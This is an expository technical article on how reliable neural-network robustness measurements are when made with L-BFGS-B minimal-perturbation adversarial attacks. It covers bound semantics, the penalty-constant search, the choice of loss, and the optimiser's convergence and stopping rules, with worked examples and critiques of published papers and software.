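# How reliable are neural network robustness measurements made with L-BFGS-B minimal-perturbation attacks?

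## The smallest perturbation that changes a label, and what a search for it can prove

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network gives it the wrong label. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* how they found such images by using numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make the network assign a label they had chosen. They used a box-constrained form of L-BFGS, now usually called L-BFGS-B, which minimises a smooth function while keeping each variable between fixed limits. Researchers have since used the size of the change to measure robustness, treating a network as more robust if it takes a larger change to fool it. Whether this measure is reliable depends on what the search can prove.

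### Classifiers, attacks and distances

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, x, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier's label, C(x), is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the highest logit.

An attacker adds a perturbation r to the image x and feeds x + r to the network. In an untargeted attack, any label other than the current one counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class t beforehand and tries to make C(x + r) = t.

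Two common measures of the size of r are the L2 norm and the L∞ norm. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white is a perturbation of size 1 in both norms. Changing all 784 pixels of a small image by 0.058 is a perturbation of size 0.058 in L∞ but about 1.62 in L2. The smallest perturbation in one norm is generally not the smallest in the other, so a distance is hard to interpret without a stated norm.

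Every pixel of the perturbed image x + r must also stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white) on the usual scale, because a result with a pixel at 1.3 is not a valid image. This requirement is called the box constraint.

With these pieces the minimal adversarial distance, d*, has a short definition:

d*(x) = the minimum of ‖r‖ over all r such that 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i, and C(x + r) ≠ C(x).

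Strictly, d* is an infimum, because the logits tie at the boundary between two labels and the label changes only just beyond it. This has no practical effect on a measured distance. Replacing the last condition with C(x + r) = t gives a targeted version, and d* is the smallest targeted distance across all the wrong classes. A targeted search can therefore overestimate d* simply because its target is not the nearest class.

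The definition compares the new label with the network's own earlier label, but many papers compare it with the true label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that papers also differ on whether the original image must be correctly classified. The choice of comparison label matters only for misclassified images, which need no change at all if the comparison is with the true label. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that a classifier with 80% accuracy then contributes a distance of zero on 20% of its images, if the attacker may pick the easiest class.

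d* is much easier to define than to compute. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, showed that the untargeted problem is non-convex even for a linear classifier. With three or more classes, a linear classifier typically keeps its current label inside a region with several flat sides and changes it everywhere outside. Two points beyond different sides can both have changed labels while the point halfway between them has not, so a search that heads for one side may miss a nearer one. For a linear classifier, fixing the target class makes the region convex, so one can solve the problem once per class and keep the smallest answer. This does not work for deep networks in general. For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, describe exact verification as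 NP-complete, and exact methods scale poorly to large networks.

### What one perturbation proves

Suppose the search returns some r, and a fresh check confirms that x + r lies inside the box and that its label has changed. The argument from there takes two lines:

1. r is one of the perturbations over which the definition of d* takes its minimum.
2. A minimum is no larger than any member of its set, so d* ≤ ‖r‖.

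The inequality d* ≤ ‖r‖ holds however the search found r, even if L-BFGS-B stopped early or settled in a poor local minimum. But it doesn't limit how far below ‖r‖ the true minimum d* can lie. A reported distance of 1.62 is equally compatible with a d* of 1.61 and a d* of 0.1.

A larger d* means a more robust network, so a valid distance ‖r‖ is an upper bound on robustness. If we measure vulnerability by, for example, 1/d*, then 1/‖r‖ is a lower bound on vulnerability, so the network is at least this easy to fool and possibly much easier.

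The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on robustness, though people often mislabel it an "upper bound on vulnerability". An upper bound on vulnerability would be a safety guarantee, because it would mean the network is at most this easy to fool. An attack cannot supply that guarantee. It requires a certified lower bound on d*, which is a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance. Carlini and Wagner likewise say that proofs give a lower bound on robustness and attacks give an upper bound, and they add that the upper bound may be useless if the attack is weak.

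Upper and lower bounds are easier to confuse when papers measure something other than distance. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, works with error rates and describes attacks as giving only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate. This is consistent with attacks giving an upper bound on the minimum distance, since a higher error rate means more vulnerability. Li and colleagues fix a radius and bound the network's worst output margin within it, so the "upper bound" they get from an attack is on that margin. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, pool the results of many attacks into a curve of accuracy against perturbation size and mistakenly call it the "best-known lower bound on robustness". It is an upper bound, because the true curve can only lie on or below the lowest curve anyone has found. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial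 Frontiers*, correctly state for the same kind of curve that each attack returns a distance at least as large as the true minimum.

All of this applies to one image at a time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper that formally defines both kinds of bound, calls them "instance-specific" because they depend on the input. To describe a whole model, researchers usually take the average or median distance over a set of images. The inequality also holds for these summaries if every image has a valid result, but it may no longer hold for the full set if failed searches are dropped. If a search succeeds on 90 images out of 100 with an average distance of 1.5, then 1.5 is an upper bound on the average d* of those 90. The other ten may be the most robust, so the average d* over all 100 could be higher than 1.5.

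### When the search finds nothing

A failed search gives no r, and so no inequality. The only distance one could honestly record is infinity, which is true but uninformative. Recording the radius at which the search stopped as a distance that the network withstands would be a mistake. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that an attack's failure within a fixed radius does not guarantee that a stronger attack would fail there too.

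This has happened more than once in practice. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, re-examined several published defences and found adversarial images that the original evaluations had missed. One defence, PixelDefend, kept 75% accuracy on small colour photographs under the original style of evaluation. Under a stronger attack with the same limit on the change to each pixel, its accuracy fell below 10%. The accuracy of a denoising defence for larger photographs fell from 75% to zero.

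Repeated failure by varied, well-tuned attacks is some evidence that a network is robust. Carlini and colleagues regard failed attempts to break a defence as the only way to come to believe in it, provided the attempts take full account of how the defence works. How much a failure counts depends entirely on how good the search was. For this reason, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which concerns text classifiers, recommends that researchers report a failed attack together with the procedure that produced it. Anybody can check a successful attack from the example itself, without knowing the procedure.

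### Three meanings of "reliable"

Asking whether an L-BFGS-B distance is reliable runs together three questions, and a number can pass one while failing another.

To be valid, a perturbed image must lie within the pixel bounds, and the network must misclassify it when someone checks it again. This takes one pass through the network and a look at the largest and smallest pixel values. If the image fails either check, the size of its perturbation does not establish an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

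Finding a valid adversarial example does not show whether its distance from the original input is close to d*. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close they came to the best result from a pool of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the same attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. APGD is a different method from L-BFGS-B, but the same problem applies to both. Two implementations of the same attack can both return genuine adversarial examples and still give very different impressions of a network's robustness. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function.

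The distances a search reports for two models are not enough to rank their robustness, because each is only an upper bound on the true distance. If a search reports 2.0 for network A and 1.5 for network B, A's true distance is at most 2.0 and B's is at most 1.5, but A's could still be 0.9 while B's is 1.4. To show that B is weaker, we need an upper bound on B's distance and some assurance that A's distance is not below that bound. Scionis and colleagues describe the same problem for fixed-budget benchmarks, where a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

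### The measurements of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues ran their search on several small networks trained on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The fully connected networks are named by their layer sizes, so 100-100-10 has two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs. They also tested linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network first trained to reproduce its input.

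The 2013 paper measured distance by what it called distortion, the square root of the mean squared change per pixel. This equals the L2 norm of the change divided by √n, where n is the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so √n is 28 and a distortion of 0.058 is an L2 distance of 0.058 × 28 ≈ 1.62.

| Model | Average distortion, 2013 | Same average in L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers | 0.062 to 0.14 | 1.74 to 3.92 |
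| 100-100-10 network | 0.058 | 1.62 |
| 200-200-10 network | 0.065 | 1.82 |
| Autoencoder-based classifier | 0.086 | 2.41 |

The two units are easy to confuse. Carlini and Wagner describe L2 in passing as "root-mean-square" distance, although their formula does not divide by n. Comparing a 2013 distortion with a later L2 figure without converting it gives an error of a factor of 28 on MNIST, and more on larger images.

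The paper's best-known figure is the average distortion needed to fool AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, which was 0.006508 over 64 photographs. That is about a ninth of the figure for the 100-100-10 digit network, but much of the gap comes from the unit, which is L2 distance divided by √n. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for such networks, 0.006508 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.46 if n counts pixels, or about 2.52 if n counts the three colour values in each pixel. The digit network's L2 distance, 1.62, falls between the two. Dividing by √n is a sensible way to express how faint a change looks when it is spread over a picture, but the choice of unit can determine which network appears weaker.

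These numbers showed that adversarial examples exist very close to ordinary images, both for simple networks and for the strongest image classifier of its day. Szegedy and colleagues also found that examples made for one network remained unusually hard for others, including networks with different layers or different training images, so the effect was not specific to one set of weights. An upper bound on the smallest perturbation is the right kind of evidence for these conclusions. The numbers did not establish that the examples were the closest ones, because the search solved the minimisation problem only approximately, and the averages do not show how good the approximation was.

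The comparison between the linear classifiers and the deeper networks is fairly reliable. With the target class fixed, the linear problem is convex, so a local search has a good chance of getting near the true minimum. If the 0.14 for the most resistant linear classifier is roughly right, then the 0.058 for the 100-100-10 network shows that the deeper network was easier to fool, since any error in 0.058 can only mean that the true value is lower. A higher figure for the deeper network would not have shown that it was harder to fool, because the search could have missed a smaller perturbation.

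The thesis *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated the L-BFGS attack on a 200-200-10 network trained on MNIST and measured a mean distortion of 0.089 over 900 examples, more than a third above the 0.065 reported in 2013. The newly trained network may have been more robust, the images and target labels may have been harder, or the search may have stopped farther from the minimum. Both averages can be correct upper bounds, each for its own network and images. Choosing between the explanations would take a stronger search on the same network with the same images and targets.

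## The penalty constant: turning the constraint into a single objective

The definition of d* puts two conditions on a perturbation, one on the label and one on the pixels, but L-BFGS-B can enforce only the pixel bounds. The version in the Python library SciPy takes a function to minimise, its gradient, a starting point and a list of bounds. The label can't be used directly in that function because it changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the optimiser no direction to follow.

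Szegedy and colleagues therefore chose a target label l, replaced the label condition with a smooth loss and added that loss to the size:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The penalty constant c sets the weight on the perturbation's size relative to the loss. If c is very large, leaving the image alone minimises the objective, and the label does not change. If c is close to zero, the objective barely penalises size, and the perturbation can be far larger than necessary. The right value differs from image to image, so an outer search has to rerun the optimiser for many values of c.

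### Which direction gives the smaller perturbation

Write s(r) for the size term and L(r) for the loss. Take two values of the constant, a < b, and let r_a and r_b be exact minimisers for each. Neither can do worse than the other on its own objective:

a·s(r_a) + L(r_a) ≤ a·s(r_b) + L(r_b)

b·s(r_b) + L(r_b) ≤ b·s(r_a) + L(r_a)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the losses gives (b − a)(s(r_b) − s(r_a)) ≤ 0. Since b − a is positive, s(r_b) ≤ s(r_a), so the perturbation cannot grow as c increases. The first line then gives L(r_a) ≤ L(r_b), so the loss cannot fall. The proof holds for any size term and any loss, convex or not, but it requires exact minimisers.

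The smallest perturbation therefore comes from the largest c that still changes the label. Szegedy and colleagues mistakenly describe a line search for the "minimum c>0" that succeeds, which, taken literally, would push c towards zero and produce the largest perturbations. The distortions they report are small, which suggests that the mistake is in the write-up rather than in the experiments.

However, the same slip appears in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which puts c on the size term but describes raising c until an adversarial example appears. With exact solves, a search that starts at a low c succeeds immediately and stops with an oversized perturbation, while one that starts too high usually moves further from success at every step.

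A likely cause of the confusion is that the objective has two equivalent forms. Dividing it by c gives |r| + C × loss, with C = 1/c. The minimisers are the same, but in this form the right constant is the smallest C for which the attack succeeds. Published versions also differ in the size term. The table includes two surveys, *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), and the attack library described in *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017).

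| Source | Size term | Constant multiplies | Search as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | norm, type unstated | size | minimum c that succeeds |
| Wiyatno and colleagues | L2 | size | raise c until success, then optionally bisect |
| *Adversarial Examples* | norm, type unstated | size | line search over c > 0 |
| *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* | L∞ | size | linear search over c |
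| Rauber and colleagues | squared L2 | size | line search for the smallest perturbation |
| Tabacof and Valle | norm, type unstated | loss | lowest C that succeeds |
| Carlini and Wagner, own L2 attack | squared L2 | loss | smallest c that succeeds |

A reported value of c means little without the objective it was used in. Below, lower-case c multiplies the perturbation size and capital C multiplies the loss.

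### Tabacof and Valle's outer search

Tabacof and Valle give the outer search in full. They use cross-entropy towards a randomly chosen target label, and their procedure needs a small positive number ε:

1. Start from C = ε. Double C and run L-BFGS-B, and repeat until the network assigns the target label.
2. Set the lower limit to 0 and the upper limit to the C that succeeded.
3. Run L-BFGS-B at the midpoint. If it succeeds, store the perturbation and lower the upper limit to the midpoint. If it fails, raise the lower limit to the midpoint.
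4. Stop when the limits are less than ε apart, and return the last perturbation that succeeded.

Zero is a safe lower limit for C because at C = 0 only the perturbation's size matters, so the best perturbation is none. Each run starts from the perturbation that the previous run found (a warm start), which saves time when neighbouring values of C have similar solutions. Tabacof and Valle cap each run at 150 iterations.

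If the doubling first succeeds at 1,024ε, it has taken ten runs, and the bisection needs eleven more to bring the limits less than ε apart. The total is 21 runs and up to 3,150 iterations for one image and one target. The first midpoint is always the last value of C that failed during the doubling, because the lower limit goes back to zero. Trying that value again would be wasteful with an exact minimiser, but a local optimiser may now succeed there because the warm start begins from a successful perturbation instead of a failed one.

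ε also fixes the precision. An absolute gap of ε is negligible if the critical C is near 1,000ε, but coarse if it is near 2ε.

### When success switches more than once

Bisection assumes that the attack switches from failure to success only once as C rises. The proof above guarantees only that the perturbation does not shrink and the loss does not grow. With cross-entropy and three or more classes, a failed attack can have a lower loss than a successful one. If the target class has probability 0.36 and the others have 0.33 and 0.31, the attack succeeds with a loss of 1.02. Raising the target's probability to 0.45 lowers the loss to 0.80, but the attack fails if another class has 0.55. So raising C can, in principle, turn a success back into a failure even when every solve is exact. Early stopping, warm starts and local minima can also cause this.

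Suppose the search succeeds for C between 2.5 and 3.5, fails between 3.5 and 6, and succeeds from 6 upwards. Doubling through 1, 2, 4 and 8 first succeeds at 8. Bisection then fails at 4, succeeds at 6, fails at 5, and converges towards 6. Neither stage tests a value between 2.5 and 3.5, where an exact optimiser would have found perturbations no larger and probably smaller. The result is still a valid upper bound on d*, but looser than necessary. Trying a coarse grid of constants first would have found the lower range, but would have required more runs.

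Carlini and Wagner measured how much the choice of constant matters, using gradient descent and a different loss. They tried constants from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST and compared the smallest successful constant with the one that gave the closest adversarial example. The smallest successful constant gave a distance within 5% of the best in 70% of cases, and within 30% of it in 98%. If every minimisation had been solved exactly, the smallest successful constant would always have given the closest example, so these gaps come from the optimiser. The gaps are measured from the best distance in the sweep, which may itself be well above d*.

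### What the software does

Foolbox minimises the loss plus λ times the squared L2 size of the perturbation, so a larger λ gives a smaller perturbation. If the user names no target, Foolbox targets the class that a simpler gradient attack reaches first. It records the smallest adversarial perturbation found during the attack. Tabacof and Valle's procedure returns the last successful perturbation, which is the smallest only if the optimiser behaves as the theory requires. Keeping the smallest takes almost no extra computation and can only tighten the upper bound on the minimal perturbation size.

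Foolbox's documentation page *Gradient-based attacks* gives the default distance as the mean squared change per pixel, which is the square of the 2013 distortion, so a distortion of 0.058 would appear as about 0.0034. Later Foolbox documentation imports the L-BFGS attack from a module named v1, so anyone repeating an old measurement needs to know which version of Foolbox it used. Rauber and colleagues ask users to report the version for this reason.

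Foolbox also offers an attack with no penalty constant. It uses SLSQP, an optimiser that accepts non-linear constraints, to minimise the distance directly under the condition that the image is adversarial. SLSQP needs far more memory than L-BFGS-B because it keeps a full matrix of curvature estimates. For the larger of Tabacof and Valle's networks, which took 146,523 input values, storing half of this symmetric matrix would take more than ten billion numbers. L-BFGS-B with their settings needs about 4.4 million for the same purpose.

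*Source code for mindarmour.attacks.lbfgs*, from Huawei's machine-learning framework MindSpore, cites Tabacof and Valle but implements only the doubling of C. It starts every run from the original image, returns the first success and never bisects, so C can end up almost twice as large as necessary. If all 30 attempts fail, it returns the last image and only logs the failure. A worse problem is that the function it passes to L-BFGS-B includes the distance, but the gradient is that of the cross-entropy alone, without C. The optimiser therefore ignores the size of the perturbation when choosing its directions. Distances from this code can still be valid upper bounds, but there is little reason to expect them to be tight.

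### Is the method exact when the loss is convex?

Szegedy and colleagues state that the penalty method would be exact for convex losses but is approximate for neural networks because they are not convex. A three-class linear classifier is enough to test the claim about convex losses, since its cross-entropy is convex in r.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with units chosen so that the pixel bounds don't matter. Under a perturbation (r₁, r₂), the source class's logit minus the target's is 1 − r₁, and the third class's logit minus the target's is −0.5 − r₂. The network predicts the target class once both differences are negative. The second is already negative without a perturbation, so only r₁ has to change. The smallest perturbation is (1, 0), with norm 1.

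Now minimise c(r₁² + r₂²) plus the cross-entropy, which here is log(1 + e^(1 − r₁) + e^(−0.5 − r₂)). Setting both derivatives to zero gives 2c·r₁ = p_source and 2c·r₂ = p_third, where each p is the probability of that class at the perturbed image. Dividing one by the other removes c:

r₂ / r₁ = e^(r₁ − r₂ − 1.5)

For every value of c, the solution lies on this curve, along which r₂ increases with r₁. The attack succeeds only if r₁ reaches 1, where the equation becomes r₂ = e^(−0.5 − r₂), so r₂ ≈ 0.405. The smallest successful perturbation the method can return is therefore (1, 0.405), at c ≈ 0.208, with a norm of 1.079. This is 8% above the true minimum, even though the loss is convex, the optimiser is exact and the constant is the best possible.

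Less careful choices of c give larger norms. A search that halves c and stops at the first success could return a norm as high as 1.69. A search for the "minimum c" would head toward c = 0.01, where the norm is 4.27.

The reason is that each exact minimiser is the smallest perturbation that achieves its own level of loss, because a smaller one with the same loss would have a lower objective. Achieving a certain loss is different from achieving a certain label. The point (1, 0) has a loss of 0.958 and (1, 0.405) has a loss of 0.877, although the source and target classes tie at both. Cross-entropy falls as the third class becomes less likely, even though that class is already less likely than the other two. With only two classes, every tie has the same loss, log 2, and the 2013 claim holds for a linear classifier.

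More classes can make the error larger. Adding seven more classes like the third, each with its own pixel, raises the best norm to √(1 + 8 × 0.164) ≈ 1.52, while the true minimum is still 1. I constructed this example to show the effect, and real classifiers share pixels between classes, so it can't be used to estimate the typical error. But the linear classifiers of 2013 also had ten classes, so if the search used cross-entropy, their distortions could be too high even with perfect optimisation. The highest of these distortions, 0.14, would have to be 2.4 times too high for the true value to match the 100-100-10 network's 0.058.

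The result also depends on the choice of size term. Replacing the squared L2 norm with the plain L2 norm gives the same point, (1, 0.405), at a different c. With the L∞ norm, as in the 2023 review, increasing r₂ doesn't increase the size term until r₂ exceeds r₁, so the method returns (1, 1). This point attains the true minimum L∞ norm of 1, but its L2 norm is 1.414.

### The logit-margin loss

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses and preferred one based on logits:

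f(x + r) = max(highest logit among the other classes − target logit, 0).

This loss is zero exactly when the target ties or wins, so lowering the score of a class the target already beats doesn't reduce it. In the three-class example it equals max(1 − r₁, −0.5 − r₂, 0). With the squared norm, any c up to 0.5 gives exactly (1, 0), so the method now returns the true distance, 1, without a finely tuned constant. Any larger c stops short of the boundary. In practice, one requires the target to win by a slightly positive margin, so that the result still gets the target label when it is classified again. The loss also has kinks where the leading class changes, and L-BFGS-B is designed for smooth functions.

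On real networks the difference was larger than 8%. Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 MNIST instances with Adam, a gradient-descent method common in network training. They searched for the constant with 20 steps of bisection, running 10,000 iterations at each step. The attack succeeded on every instance with both of the losses below.

| Target class | Mean L2, cross-entropy | Mean L2, logit margin |
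|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 2.46 | 1.94 |
| Random | 4.35 | 3.47 |
| Hardest | 7.76 | 6.03 |

Cross-entropy gave distances 25% to 29% higher, which shows that the choice of loss alone can change a reported distance by a quarter. These results came from attacks using Adam, so they don't measure L-BFGS-B's error.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the gap to gradients. They report an average gradient for cross-entropy of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example, so a constant large enough to start the search is far too large by the end. This explanation fits targeted cross-entropy less well than a loss based on the target's probability. That probability is nearly flat where the network is confident in another class, but taking its logarithm restores the slope. With two classes, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the difference between the logits is close to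 1 at an original image the network classifies confidently and 1/2 at the boundary. Part of the gap may instead arise because classes the target already outscores still affect the loss.

### Distances that no constant can reach

Without convexity, the penalty method can fail even in one dimension. Let r run from 0 to 2, let the loss be 1 − r³, and let the label change at r = 1, where the loss reaches zero. The true minimum distance is 1. The objective is

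c·r² + 1 − r³.

The objective's derivative is r(2c − 3r), so the objective rises at first and then falls, and its minimum is at one end of the range. At r = 0 it equals 1, and at r = 2 it equals 4c − 7. The minimiser is therefore 2 for c below 2 and 0 for c above 2, and at c = 2 both are minimisers. However precisely the outer search locates c = 2, it will still return a distance of 2, twice the true value.

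A plot of the lowest achievable loss against the size term shows why. Minimising c × size + loss means sliding a straight line of slope −c up until it touches the curve. The line can touch only points on the curve's lower convex hull, which here are just the two ends, because the curve bulges upwards between them. The curve's shape depends on how size is measured. For example, penalising r⁴ instead of r² gives exactly r = 1 at c = 0.75.

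Carlini and Wagner write that some constant always makes the penalised optimum match the constrained one. Their definition allows any loss that is at or below zero exactly when the attack succeeds. This claim is too general, because the loss 1 − r³ meets that condition and yet no constant makes the two optima match. Clipping the loss at zero, as their preferred loss does, fixes this example, since max(1 − r³, 0) gives r = 1 for every c below 1. This again assumes an exact optimiser. A local optimiser that starts from the original image stays at r = 0 for every positive c, because the slope there is zero and any small step within the range increases the objective.

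With warm starts, whether the unclipped version succeeds at a given constant also depends on which constants the search tried before it. For c between 2 and 3, a local optimiser stays where it starts, so it succeeds from r = 2 and fails from r = 0.

One repair is to bisect the line segment between the original image and the adversarial example. Each step tests the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends have different outcomes. Starting from r = 2, ten tests locate the boundary at r = 1 to within 0.002, and each test takes one pass through the network and no gradients. Every point on the segment satisfies the pixel bounds because both ends do. If the label switches several times along the segment, the bisection may settle on a switch that is not the nearest to the original image, but it never returns a point farther away than the adversarial example it started with.

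Segment bisection corrects the length of a perturbation but not its direction. In the three-class example, it leaves the norm at 1.079 because (1, 0.405) is already on the boundary.

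## How L-BFGS-B takes steps and decides to stop

Most of the results about the penalty constant assumed that each run of the optimiser ends at an exact minimiser, which L-BFGS-B doesn't guarantee. The algorithm moves through a series of points, each with a lower objective value than the last, and stops when one of several numerical rules applies. Some of those rules can apply far from any minimum, and the software may still report that the run converged.

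*A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, a report by Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, sets out the method. It became a journal article in 1995, with Ciyou Zhu as an additional co-author. The four released the Fortran code as *Algorithm 778* in 1997, and José Luis Morales and Nocedal revised it in 2011. According to *lbfgsb.f90 Source File*, a modernised copy of the code, the revision improved one phase of the iteration and corrected an error in how the program estimated machine precision, the relative accuracy of the computer's arithmetic.

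### One iteration

Write x for the current image, f for the objective and g for its gradient, which has one component per pixel. The algorithm approximates f near x by a quadratic model:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g·d + ½ d·Bd.

The matrix B estimates the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as x moves. L-BFGS-B builds this estimate from changes in the gradient, without computing second derivatives. After each step it stores two vectors, the change in position, s, and the change in gradient, y. In one dimension the curvature estimate is y/s. If the slope goes from −3 to −1 over a step of 0.5, the curvature is about 4, and the model's minimum is another 0.25 along.

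The algorithm keeps only the last m pairs, hence the "limited memory" in its name. Byrd and colleagues construct B as a multiple of the identity matrix plus a correction of rank at most 2m. With 15 pairs, as in Tabacof and Valle's attack, the correction covers at most 30 directions in a space of up to 146,523 dimensions, and B has the same curvature in all the others.

B must also be positive definite, meaning that the model curves upwards in every direction. To keep it that way, the algorithm discards any pair for which s·y is not sufficiently positive. A neural network's loss often curves downwards, so the model can be bowl-shaped where the objective is not.

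The next point comes from three calculations.

1. **The generalised Cauchy point.** Start at x and move in the direction of −g. When a pixel reaches 0 or 1, hold it there and let the others continue. This traces a path with corners, and the generalised Cauchy point is the first local minimum of the model along it.
2. **Minimisation over the free variables.** Fix the pixels that are at a bound at the Cauchy point. Minimise the model over the remaining pixels, ignoring their bounds, then shorten the move if it leaves the box. The 2011 revision changed this phase.
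3. **The step-length line search.** Draw a line from x to the resulting point and search along it for a step that lowers the true objective by enough.

For example, two pixels might start at (0.2, 0.6) with gradient (1, 0.5) on the first iteration, when B is the identity. The first pixel reaches 0 after a path length of t = 0.2 and stays there. The second continues until t = 1, where the model is lowest, and ends at 0.1, so the Cauchy point is (0, 0.1). Minimising over the second pixel then leaves it unchanged, because the identity matrix contains no further curvature information. On later iterations, this minimisation is the more useful of the two calculations.

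The line search is necessary because the quadratic model may be wrong, but the model's direction d does point downhill. Byrd and colleagues show that the model is lower at x + d than at x, so g·d + ½ d·Bd is negative. Since the second term is positive, g·d must be negative.

The report by Byrd and colleagues describes a line search that starts with the full step and shortens it until the objective has fallen sufficiently. The 1995 article and the released code use a more elaborate search by Moré and Thuente. The documentation of lbfgsb, a Python implementation, gives the two conditions that this search tries to meet for a step length α:

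f(x + αd) ≤ f(x) + μα g·d (sufficient decrease)

|g(x + αd)·d| ≤ η |g·d| (curvature)

The first condition, sufficient decrease, rules out steps that barely lower the objective. The second, the curvature condition, requires the slope along d to have flattened, which rules out steps that are far too short. *An L-BFGS-B-NS Optimizer for Non-Smooth Functions* (Henao, 2014) gives 10⁻⁴ for μ and 0.9 for η as common choices. When a pixel bound cuts the step short, the curvature condition may be impossible to meet, and Henao notes that sufficient decrease is then enough.

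### What the theory promises

SAS's *Line-Search Algorithm*, the documentation of a commercial solver, states that a step meeting both conditions always exists if the direction points downhill and the objective has a lower limit. This assumes that the gradient is continuous and the step length has no upper limit.

Getting from acceptable steps to convergence takes a stronger assumption. Suppose the gradient can change by at most K times the distance moved. The curvature condition then forces the step to have a certain minimum length, and sufficient decrease turns that length into a minimum fall in the objective:

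fall ≥ μ(1 − η)(g·d)² / (K‖d‖²).

The objective cannot decrease without limit, so the right-hand side must shrink to zero. If the angle between the search directions and the gradient also stays bounded away from 90 degrees, the gradient must shrink to zero too.

Even under favourable assumptions, this argument only shows that the iterations approach a stationary point, where the gradient (or, with bounds, the projected gradient) is zero. That point may be a poor local minimum, and the argument doesn't limit the number of iterations needed to reach it. Byrd and colleagues prove that each direction is downhill but give no convergence theorem for the whole algorithm. Their numerical tests don't show how often it ends in a poor local minimum, because they chose only problems on which all the compared methods reached the same solution.

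### The stopping rules

The released code has two convergence tests. The first looks at the relative fall in the objective over one iteration:

(fₖ − fₖ₊₁) / max(|fₖ|, |fₖ₊₁|, 1) ≤ factr × ε,

where ε is machine precision, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. The second looks at the largest component of the projected gradient:

maxᵢ |proj gᵢ| ≤ pgtol.

Byrd and colleagues define the projected gradient as P(x − g) − x, where P moves any pixel outside the box back to the nearest bound. If the gradient is 0.3, the projected gradient is −0.3 for a pixel at 0.5. For a pixel at 0.1, it is −0.1, because the pixel hits the bound after moving that far. For a pixel already at 0, it is zero, because the pixel can't go any lower.

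A run can also end when it reaches a limit on the number of iterations, function evaluations, or trial steps in one line search. SciPy's documentation for *fmin_l_bfgs_b* gives the defaults and exit codes.

| Rule | Setting | Default | Exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative fall in objective | factr | 10⁷ (a threshold of 2.2 × 10⁻⁹) | 0, converged |
| Largest projected-gradient component | pgtol | 10⁻⁵ | 0, converged |
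| Iterations | maxiter | 15,000 | 1, limit reached |
| Function evaluations | maxfun | 15,000 | 1, limit reached |
| Trial steps in one line search | maxls | 20 | 2, other reason |

SciPy's newer interface, described in *minimize(method=’L-BFGS-B’)*, replaces factr, which is multiplied by ε to get the threshold, with ftol, which is the threshold itself. Copying factr = 10⁷ into ftol sets the threshold to ten million, and the run will almost certainly stop after one iteration.

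The gradient test uses an absolute tolerance, so it depends on the pixel scale. If an attack stores pixels on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every gradient component is 255 times smaller. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵ is then equivalent to 0.00255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

The form of the objective matters for the same reason. Size + C × loss is C times as large as the equivalent c × size + loss, with c = 1/C, and so is its gradient. At C = 100, a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ on the first form is equivalent to 10⁻⁷ on the second. L-BFGS-B can therefore stop at different points on the two forms, even with the same software settings.

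How much a small error in the objective affects the distance depends on c. If the loss is convex and the size term is squared L2, any point whose objective is within δ of the minimum lies within √(δ/c) of the minimiser. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and c = 0.01, that is an L2 distance of 0.01, which is negligible compared with the distances of 1.6 or more reported in 2013. However, the relative-fall rule measures how much the objective fell in the last step rather than δ, so one unusually short step can end a run that is still far from the minimum.

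SciPy's limits for L-BFGS-B are 15,000 iterations and 15,000 function evaluations. Each iteration needs at least one evaluation, so a run reaches the evaluation limit no later than the iteration limit. If each line search took 20 evaluations, a run would reach the evaluation limit after 750 iterations.

Tabacof and Valle's cap of 150 iterations is one hundredth of SciPy's default. Byrd and colleagues' results give some idea of how many iterations L-BFGS-B may need, although their test problems were not neural networks. One problem with 1,024 variables took between 107 and 474 iterations under their direct method, depending on the bounds. Another with only 44 variables took more than 900. The number of pixels is therefore a poor guide to how many iterations an attack needs.

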